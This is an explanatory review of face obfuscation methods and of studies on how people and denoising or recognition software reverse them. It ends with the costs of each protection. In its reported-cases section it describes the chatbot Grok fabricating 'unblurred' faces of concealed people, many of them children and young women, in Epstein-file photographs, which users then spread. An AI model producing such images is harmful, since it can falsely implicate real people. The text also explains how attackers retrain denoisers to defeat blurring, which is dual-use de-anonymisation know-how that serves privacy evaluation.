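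People who don't know a face make many mistakes even with clear pictures. Viewers in Li and colleagues' test got 23% of the unaltered photographs wrong, and Burton and colleagues describe an experiment in which people failed about a quarter of the time to pick a face from ten good photographs. People are also not very good at knowing when they are wrong. On a confidence scale from 1 to 7, Li and colleagues' viewers averaged 5.21 when they were right about a blurred face and 4.36 when they were wrong.

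People recognise familiar faces better because they have seen them in varied conditions, according to *The influence of familiarity on memory for faces and mask wearing*. Seeing a face in different lighting, poses and expressions teaches them which differences between pictures to ignore. A stranger can't easily tell whether two pictures differ because the lighting changed or because they show different people. A friend may also know where the picture was taken and who was there, which narrows the candidates.

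A face can seem familiar even when viewers cannot name it. Carlaw, Huebert and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting a familiar person behind the surgical mask*, describe earlier research in which viewers could not identify famous faces obscured by random noise, yet rated them as more familiar than equally noisy unknown faces. A date or a location might be enough for viewers to name such a face, though the ratings do not test this.

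Knowing someone personally does not always let a viewer recognise their obfuscated face. In *Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017), 31 students tried to recognise ten celebrities and ten fellow students at four levels of pixelization. The researchers expected the students to recognise one another more easily, but pixelization hid both groups equally well. Even the strongest level did not prevent recognition completely. Li and colleagues also cite a test of Face/Off, a system that blurs people's faces in shared group photographs, in which users failed to recognise their friends in 82.7% of the blurred pictures. Familiarity raises the risk of recognition, but a friend may still fail to recognise someone if the blur is strong enough or the face is small.

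Surveys suggest that people don't choose obfuscations by how well they work. In Li and colleagues' study, 81 participants had once withheld a photograph for privacy reasons but would have shared it with some obfuscation. Face blurring was their most popular choice, at 26%, although strangers still identified blurred faces correctly 64% of the time. Only 2% chose a solid box over the face. In Todt and colleagues' survey, blurring, noise and a bar over the eyes all scored above average for looking natural, perhaps because people are used to seeing them.

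### People compared with recognisers

Todt and colleagues also compared people with software. They showed 98 volunteers pairs of faces, one clear and one obfuscated, and asked whether both showed the same person. Volunteers could answer yes, no or not sure. Three face recognition systems were tested on the same pairs after a denoiser had restored the obfuscated face. The test covered eleven obfuscation methods, with four matching and four non-matching pairs for each.

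The recognisers usually did slightly better than the volunteers. For most methods, their F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were within 0.15 of each other. The gap was large only for block permutation, because the denoiser can put the shuffled blocks back in order and a person can't. The volunteers did better on two methods that hide nearly everything, but both they and the recognisers scored low on these.

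This comparison is weak evidence that software now outperforms people. There were only four matching pairs per method, so the three recognisers together gave just 12 answers on them for each method. Todt and colleagues describe calculating F1 on the matching pairs, which would leave out false matches, although F1 normally counts both false and missed matches. Only the volunteers could answer "not sure", which probably lowered their scores. They also never saw the restored faces, so the study doesn't show whether a denoiser would help a human viewer. Zhai and colleagues did not test that either.

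An earlier experiment also found people and software close together. Orsten-Hooge, Baragchizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Automated Identity Masking (AIM) Methods with Human Perception*, had 160 students study clear photographs of drivers and then try to recognise them in five-second videos. The videos were either unaltered or masked by one of eight methods, such as replacing the face with an avatar or with an outline of its edges. The researchers measured accuracy with d′, which compares how often viewers recognise people they have studied with how often they wrongly recognise people they have not:

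d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and a score of zero means viewers cannot tell the two groups apart. The students scored 1.11 on unmasked videos, equivalent to 71% hits and 29% false alarms for someone with no bias towards yes or no. On masked videos they scored between 0.16 and 0.59. A face-recognition neural network performed about as well as the students. For both, some masks hid the drivers much better than others. The students had only just learned the faces, though, so the drivers' friends might have done better.

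### Blurring on YouTube and Street View

The best evidence on YouTube's blur is still McPherson and colleagues' 2016 parrot attack, which succeeded on more than half of the blurred frames. Their 96% accuracy figure is for mosaics with 16-pixel cells, though Inverse, a news site, reported it as the accuracy on even the most heavily blurred images. Real video may reveal more than the still photographs McPherson and colleagues used, since viewers in Lander and colleagues' study recognised moving faces better.

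Google Street View has a longer record but provides less evidence about whether blurring can be undone. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* reported in 2020 that there had been no major deblurring incidents. That is reassuring, but it doesn't come from a test, and someone who succeeded might keep quiet about it. Street View faces may also be hard to recover because passers-by are often far from the camera, so their faces may have held little detail before Google blurred them.

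The same 2020 paper measured two other weaknesses that apply to any automatic blurring of people in the street. The first is that the detector misses some faces, which would then stay unblurred. On three of the paper's five collections of surveillance pictures, a detector built for small faces missed roughly one face in ten.

Blurring faces also does little to stop software from following a person's body. Researchers tested six models on finding the same pedestrian in pictures from other cameras, a task called person re-identification. On average, the first result was right 66.69% of the time before blurring and 65.45% afterwards. Retraining the models on blurred pictures raised this to 66.25%. These models match clothes and build, so they can connect a blurred passer-by with another picture taken around the same time, but finding the person's name requires a clear or labelled picture.

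Commercial face search services could supply that name, because they compare a face with pictures from across the web. Parnami, Todt, Zhai and their colleagues ran their own recognisers on galleries of 300 to 6,084 people, so their recognition rates can't predict how such a service would perform. False matches are a much bigger problem in a larger gallery. If a service searched a billion photographs and wrongly matched one in a million, a single search would return about 1,000 wrong pictures.

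Raynal, Achanta and Humbert (2020), in *Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, blended together pictures of dogs and everyday objects rather than faces, in some cases after blurring, pixelating or adding noise to them. They then asked 24 people and Google's image-labelling service what the pictures showed. People could recognise more heavily obfuscated pictures than the service could. The service had not adapted to the obfuscation, so this was a naive attack, and people often do better than software in such attacks.

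### Reported cases

Anyone can now ask a chatbot to "unblur" a face without training a denoiser. After the US Justice Department released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to reveal concealed faces in the published photographs. Bellingcat, an investigative group, reviewed 31 such requests made between 30 January and 5 February. Grok returned an image for 27 of them, according to the AI Incident Database (2026), a catalogue of reported harms from AI. After Bellingcat contacted X, such requests appeared to be blocked.

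Grok's images could not have revealed anyone's face. Futurism's *Grok Grotesqueries* reports that many of the photographs showed children and young women with black boxes over their faces. A solid box leaves nothing to restore, so Grok had to invent the faces, and some looked convincing while others were absurd. CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, reports that people then spread the fake images. A convincing invented face is still dangerous, because it may resemble a real person who has nothing to do with the case.

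Bellingcat could count these requests because users made them in public. Someone who privately restores a lightly blurred photograph and recognises a colleague has no reason to announce it, so failures and false matches probably dominate the reported cases. Reports also rarely give the strength of the blur, and without it a case can't be compared with the laboratory results. The Epstein photographs are an exception because the black boxes clearly removed everything, but for the same reason they don't show what Grok would do with a light blur.

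Investigators have reversed an obfuscation at least once. German police specialists undid a digital swirl that hid a man's face in photographs of child abuse, and in October 2007 Interpol asked the public to help identify him. People who knew the man recognised him, and Thai police arrested him less than two weeks after the appeal.

A swirl is much easier to reverse than a heavy blur. It moves pixels around the centre of the face without averaging many of them together, so untwisting the picture restores most of the detail, much as a denoiser can put shuffled blocks back in order. People who knew the man could recognise him from the restored face, so the police did not need him to be in any gallery. A face restored from a heavy blur would include some guessed features, and if investigators published it, callers might recognise somebody else.

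## Which obfuscations hold up, and what they cost

The simplest way to hide a face better is to strengthen the same obfuscation. This works well against weak attacks but much less well against strong ones.

### Stronger settings

Widening the blur from K = 37 to K = 81 defeated the naive attack in Zhai and colleagues' test, but Revelio lost only about four percentage points. Testing the wider blur with only an ordinary recogniser would therefore have made it look safe. Hao and colleagues' denoise-first attack, which uses an older denoiser, dropped more, from 51.9% to 36.7%, as the kernel grew from 25 to 35 pixels.

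The strongest blurs tested were well below the level that would guarantee safety. Zhai and colleagues went up to a σ of 4.9% of the picture's width, and Parnami and colleagues up to 6.0%, but with a small denoiser. Two parrot attacks went further. Hanisch and colleagues still identified more than 60% of people at 6.9%, and Tekli and colleagues 81% at 7.8%. By a rough calculation, σ would have to be about a quarter of the face's width, over five times the heavy blur, for rounding to erase even the strongest pattern that repeats twice across the face. A blur that strong would leave the face a nearly uniform colour, so a solid box would work as well.

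Coarser mosaics defeat denoisers. When the mosaic had only nine colours, Hao and colleagues' denoise-first attack identified just 0.6% of faces, but their parrot attack still identified 32.3%. Even a single colour can reveal some information. When Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced each handwritten digit with its average shade, a model trained on such pictures identified 22.06% of the digits, about twice the rate of guessing, probably because a 1 uses less ink than an 8. The average colour of a face depends on skin tone and lighting, which can't single out one person among thousands but might rule out half of a short list.

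Of the three methods, only noise adds something the attacker can't predict. Doubling it from σ = 40 to σ = 80 more than halved the re-identification rate that Parnami and colleagues got after denoising. The strongest noise they tested was σ = 200. Todt and colleagues also stopped there, and could still partly reverse the noise at that level with a better denoiser.

### Changing the picture after blurring

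Zhai and colleagues also tried to defeat their own attack. They used the lighter blur, K = 37, which is the harder case for a defender because Revelio reverses it perfectly. In three tests, they rotated the blurred pictures by 180 degrees, added noise, or compressed them as JPEG files. In a fourth, they replaced the Gaussian blur with a box blur, which gives every pixel in a 31-pixel window the same weight.

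| Change | Typical error of the restored picture, in grey levels | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% |
| Rotation | 11 | 87.62% |
| JPEG compression | 35 | 0% |
| Box blur | 47 | 0% |
| Added noise | 69 | 0% |
| JPEG compression, after retraining the denoiser | 13 | 88.66% |

(The typical errors follow from the PSNR values in the paper.)

The blurred pictures differ from the originals by about 18 levels, and after compression, box blur or noise, the denoiser's output differed by more. The denoiser had learned to amplify the faint patterns that a Gaussian blur leaves behind, by a factor of about 15 for patterns that repeat every 16 pixels. It amplifies small errors from compression or noise by the same factor.

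A denoiser trained on Gaussian blur fails on box blur for a different reason. A striped pattern that repeats every 20 pixels keeps about 18% of its contrast under the Gaussian blur and about 20% under the box blur, but the box blur also swaps light and dark. The denoiser would therefore strengthen the stripes in the wrong places. The information is still there, and a denoiser trained on box blur could learn to swap the stripes back.

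Zhai and colleagues overcame JPEG compression by training the denoiser further on pictures that they had both blurred and compressed, which raised the number of faces identified from 0 to 86 out of 97. They had used the default compression setting of a common image library, so the defence was little more than saving the picture as an ordinary JPEG, as most photographs on the web already are. An attacker who worked with real photographs would have trained on compressed ones from the start.

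The denoiser was not retrained for noise or box blur, so those two zeros show only that it failed on obfuscations it had not been trained to remove. I expect retraining would defeat box blur as it did JPEG, since Mahloujifar and colleagues' search could approximately reverse the same kind of uniform blur on a licence plate. Noise is harder to predict, because it permanently hides the finest surviving patterns. But the broad patterns that were enough for Revelio at K = 81 should survive noise of this strength, because averaging over a 16 by 16 pixel patch reduces the noise sixteenfold.

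A re-identification rate of zero against an attacker who hasn't adapted to the obfuscation is weak evidence that it protects the person pictured. The publisher chooses an obfuscation once, but copies of the picture may circulate for years. An attacker can study the picture, guess how it was obfuscated, and train a new denoiser whenever better ones appear. The person pictured needs to know how much identifying information is left, but a test with last year's denoiser measures how much the new obfuscation differs from the one that denoiser was trained on.

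Zhai and colleagues suggest that a defender could choose the processing steps and their settings at random for each picture, so that an attacker doesn't know which were used. How much protection this adds depends on what is random. If the software picks one of four methods at one of ten strengths, an attacker can train on all 40 combinations. The attacker can also often work out the choice from the picture itself, as Zhai and colleagues' network did when it estimated the kernel size. In 2018, Sarwar and colleagues made the settings harder to guess with a filter that varies its blur across the face, though they tested it before diffusion models could restore faces. Adding fresh random noise to every pixel or cell protects much better, because even an attacker who knows the exact method can't subtract the noise. Zhai and colleagues themselves see no need for this contest between defender and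 attacker, since covering the face with a black or white square would end it.

### The disagreement over DP-Pix

DP-Pix, which adds random noise to a mosaic, is the main attempt to use that kind of randomness. Four very different experiments have tested it. Parnami and colleagues found that denoising barely helped against it, Todt and colleagues partly reversed it, and Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that it resists reversal. Fan, who proposed the method, tested it in 2019 with a parrot attack on the 40 people in the AT&T collection.

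| Study | Pictures | Cells across | Average noise per cell, in grey levels | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parnami and colleagues | Faces | 8 to 42 | 0.85 to 21 | Small denoiser with a narrow window | Low rates, little gain |
| Todt and colleagues | Faces | 19 | 5.7 | Denoisers that use much more of the face | Partly reversed |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Digits and licence plates | 1 to 4 | About 8 | Search without a prior | No real gain |
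| Fan | Faces | 6 | 16 to 159 | Recogniser retrained on DP-Pix | 77.5% down to 3.75% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues' result is the weakest evidence for DP-Pix. They designed their search for obfuscations that always give the same output, and they write that a randomised one would need a different method, which they left out. The search also fails on plain mosaics, so its failure on DP-Pix is not evidence that the noise works. When they trained a model on DP-Pix pictures instead, the noise lowered its accuracy by only about three to six percentage points. It read 80.87% of handwritten digits in 4 by 4 cells, compared with 83.54% for the plain mosaic, and 49.23% of house numbers, compared with 55.07%.

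Fan's experiment is the most useful because it varies the noise and keeps everything else fixed. The recogniser identified 96.25% of faces under a plain mosaic. With noise averaging 16 levels it identified 77.5%, with 32 levels 43.75%, and with 159 levels 3.75%, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing. These rates would be lower if the recogniser had to choose among thousands of people. But the lightest noise in this test was almost three times what Todt and colleagues used, and most faces were still identifiable. The low rates in the 2022 study are therefore probably due more to its weak attacker than to the noise.

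DP-Pix can protect a face, but only with noise far above the levels in the two denoiser studies that disagree. The privacy parameter ε is a poor guide to how much noise that is. Fan also tested DP-Blur, which adds the noise to a finer mosaic and then blurs the result. At the same ε of 1 and with the same number of protected pixels, the retrained recogniser identified 17.5% of faces under DP-Blur and 77.5% under DP-Pix. Cells 4 pixels wide need 16 times as much noise as cells 16 pixels wide to meet the same guarantee, and the blur averages away only part of it. Fan did not test a denoiser on either method.

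Todt and colleagues object more generally that differential privacy guarantees assume unrelated data points, whereas neighbouring pixels in a face are closely related. DP Snow, which turns half the pixels grey, meets the formal definition of differential privacy, yet an attacker can fill in most grey pixels from the ones beside them.

### Covering or replacing the face

According to anlen and Ivens, blurring and pixelization degrade information without fully removing it. A solid box removes it, but Zhai and colleagues warn that the box must cover the whole face, not only the eyes.

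A synthetic face looks less harsh, but its safety depends on how the software makes it. Some programs delete the real face and generate a new one in its place. DeepPrivacy does this using only five key points from the original, so little of the real face can leak into the result. After denoising, recognisers in Todt and colleagues' test identified at most 15% of the faces from any synthetic method. The drawback is that the new face often has a different expression, gaze, age or sex.

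Other programs edit the real face but keep as much of it as they can, and ordinary recognisers rarely match the result to the original person. In *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025), three recognisers matched at most 1.1% of faces altered by one such program, G2Face, to the same person, compared with 91% to 99.6% of clear faces. But G2Face is designed to let a key holder recover the original, so the altered image must retain some information about it.

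In *HYDRO*, Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) trained a network for each editing program to restore altered faces without a key, using pairs of original and altered faces. They then checked how often five recognisers matched the restored faces to the right person, at a threshold that lets through one false match in 1,000. On faces from a collection of videos, the average match rate was 100% for G2Face and between 94% and 100% for four similar programs. RiDDLE, which encrypts the face's position in a face generator's abstract space, protected identities better, with a match rate of 47%.

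Their own program, also called HYDRO, is meant to destroy these traces. One network edits the face, the program adds a little random noise to the result, and a diffusion model cleans up the noise in a single step, so the denoiser here is part of the defence. Rosberg and colleagues adapted their attack to HYDRO by training it on the program's finished output, then varied the noise to see what each part contributed.

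| Version of HYDRO | Matched to the right person after the attack | FID (lower is more realistic) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 97% | 7.3 |
| Weak noise, no cleaning | 4% | 144.1 |
| Weak noise, then cleaning | 14% | 3.9 |
| Medium noise, then cleaning | 10% | 3.6 |
| Strongest noise, then cleaning | 8% | 4.1 |

The noise provides nearly all the protection. Cleaning makes the face presentable, but at the weakest noise it also raised the attack's success from 4% to 14%. This may be partly because HYDRO uses the original picture again during cleaning. It gives the diffusion model a reversed copy of the real face's embedding, then blends the model's output with the original picture. Either step could bring back some of what the noise had hidden. A cleaned picture may also be easier for the attacking network to learn from.

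Eight percent is a large improvement on 97%, but it is still 80 times the false match rate. Rosberg and colleagues are right that nobody can recover the edited face exactly without knowing the random noise, but an attacker needs only enough of the face to identify the person. Their attack used a single network design and restored each face once. Nobody has yet tested HYDRO against an attack like Revelio, which uses a diffusion model, many attempts per picture and other photographs of the target.

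*DPFace* (Li, Ashok and Clifton, 2025) takes a more formal approach. It adds random noise to the abstract description from which a face generator produces a face, and defines privacy for the resulting image using ideas from differential privacy. Changing every feature at once makes more sense for hiding an identity than protecting a fixed number of pixels, as DP-Pix does.

### What stays outside the face

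These methods limit what a denoiser or face recogniser can do with the face, but they leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose face is covered but whose shirt shows the team and number. HYDRO deliberately keeps hair, glasses, clothes and background so that the picture stays more useful. In Li and colleagues' 2017 study, viewers identified people better than chance when a box covered the face, but not when it covered the whole body. A street sign or a friend's uncovered face can also identify someone.

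### What protection costs

Hiding faces in training images reduces the performance of computer vision models very little. Mahloujifar and colleagues obfuscated the faces in large image collections, trained models on them and compared these with models trained on the clear images. They measured ImageNet accuracy, which is the share of photographs for which the model names the main object correctly, and average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, for outlining objects and for matching pixels to points on a human body.

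| Faces in the training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Outlining objects | Body pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75.85% | 38.6 | 63.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 74.98% | 37.7 | 61.7 |
| One average colour | 75.36% | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| DP-Pix, 4 by 4 cells | 75.33% | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| Black box | 75.09% | 37.7 | 61.0 |

In their summary, they rank blur as preserving the most usefulness and a black box the least. The pose results fit that, but on ImageNet blur did worst. The differences are so small that many may be due to chance. In another experiment, they trained a model on 2.1 billion image-caption pairs, and its accuracy on traffic signs was 35.52% with the original faces and 38.98% with blurred ones. Blurring faces can hardly help a model recognize traffic signs, so that gap is probably ordinary variation between training runs.

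Faces mattered most for pose estimation, and even there replacing blur with a black box lowered performance by only 0.7 points. So for tasks that don't depend on the face, a dataset publisher who blurs faces rather than covering them with a box gives up a lot of protection for almost no gain in usefulness. A study of drivers' attention, however, needs to know where they are looking, which a box hides completely. HYDRO was trained to preserve gaze direction for such uses, but it takes more computing time, about 62 milliseconds per picture on a professional graphics card, compared with 43 without the diffusion step.

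For photographs meant for people to look at, the drawback of obfuscation is how it changes their appearance. Todt and colleagues showed 450 regular social media users ten celebrity photographs, each either clear or altered by one of their fifteen methods. Each person saw every photograph once and rated on a seven-point scale whether it was appealing, whether it showed a natural human being and whether they would use the method themselves.

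Clear photographs looked the most natural, followed closely by Fawkes, whose changes are too small to notice but easy for a denoiser to undo. The familiar blur, noise and eye bar also looked fairly natural, but all three leave the face open to attack. Only DeepPrivacy scored above the average of 0.57 for naturalness and also resisted reversal, with the methods that average ten faces close behind. Some other methods looked unnatural and were still easy to reverse. So one method could look more natural than another without protecting the face less.

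The ratings are a limited guide for publishers. The photographs were small and cropped to the face. The raters were also looking at strangers, and an invented face might look much less natural on a friend. Todt and colleagues did not include a box over the whole face, the one cover that leaves no part of the face for a denoiser to use, so its effect on appearance remains unmeasured.
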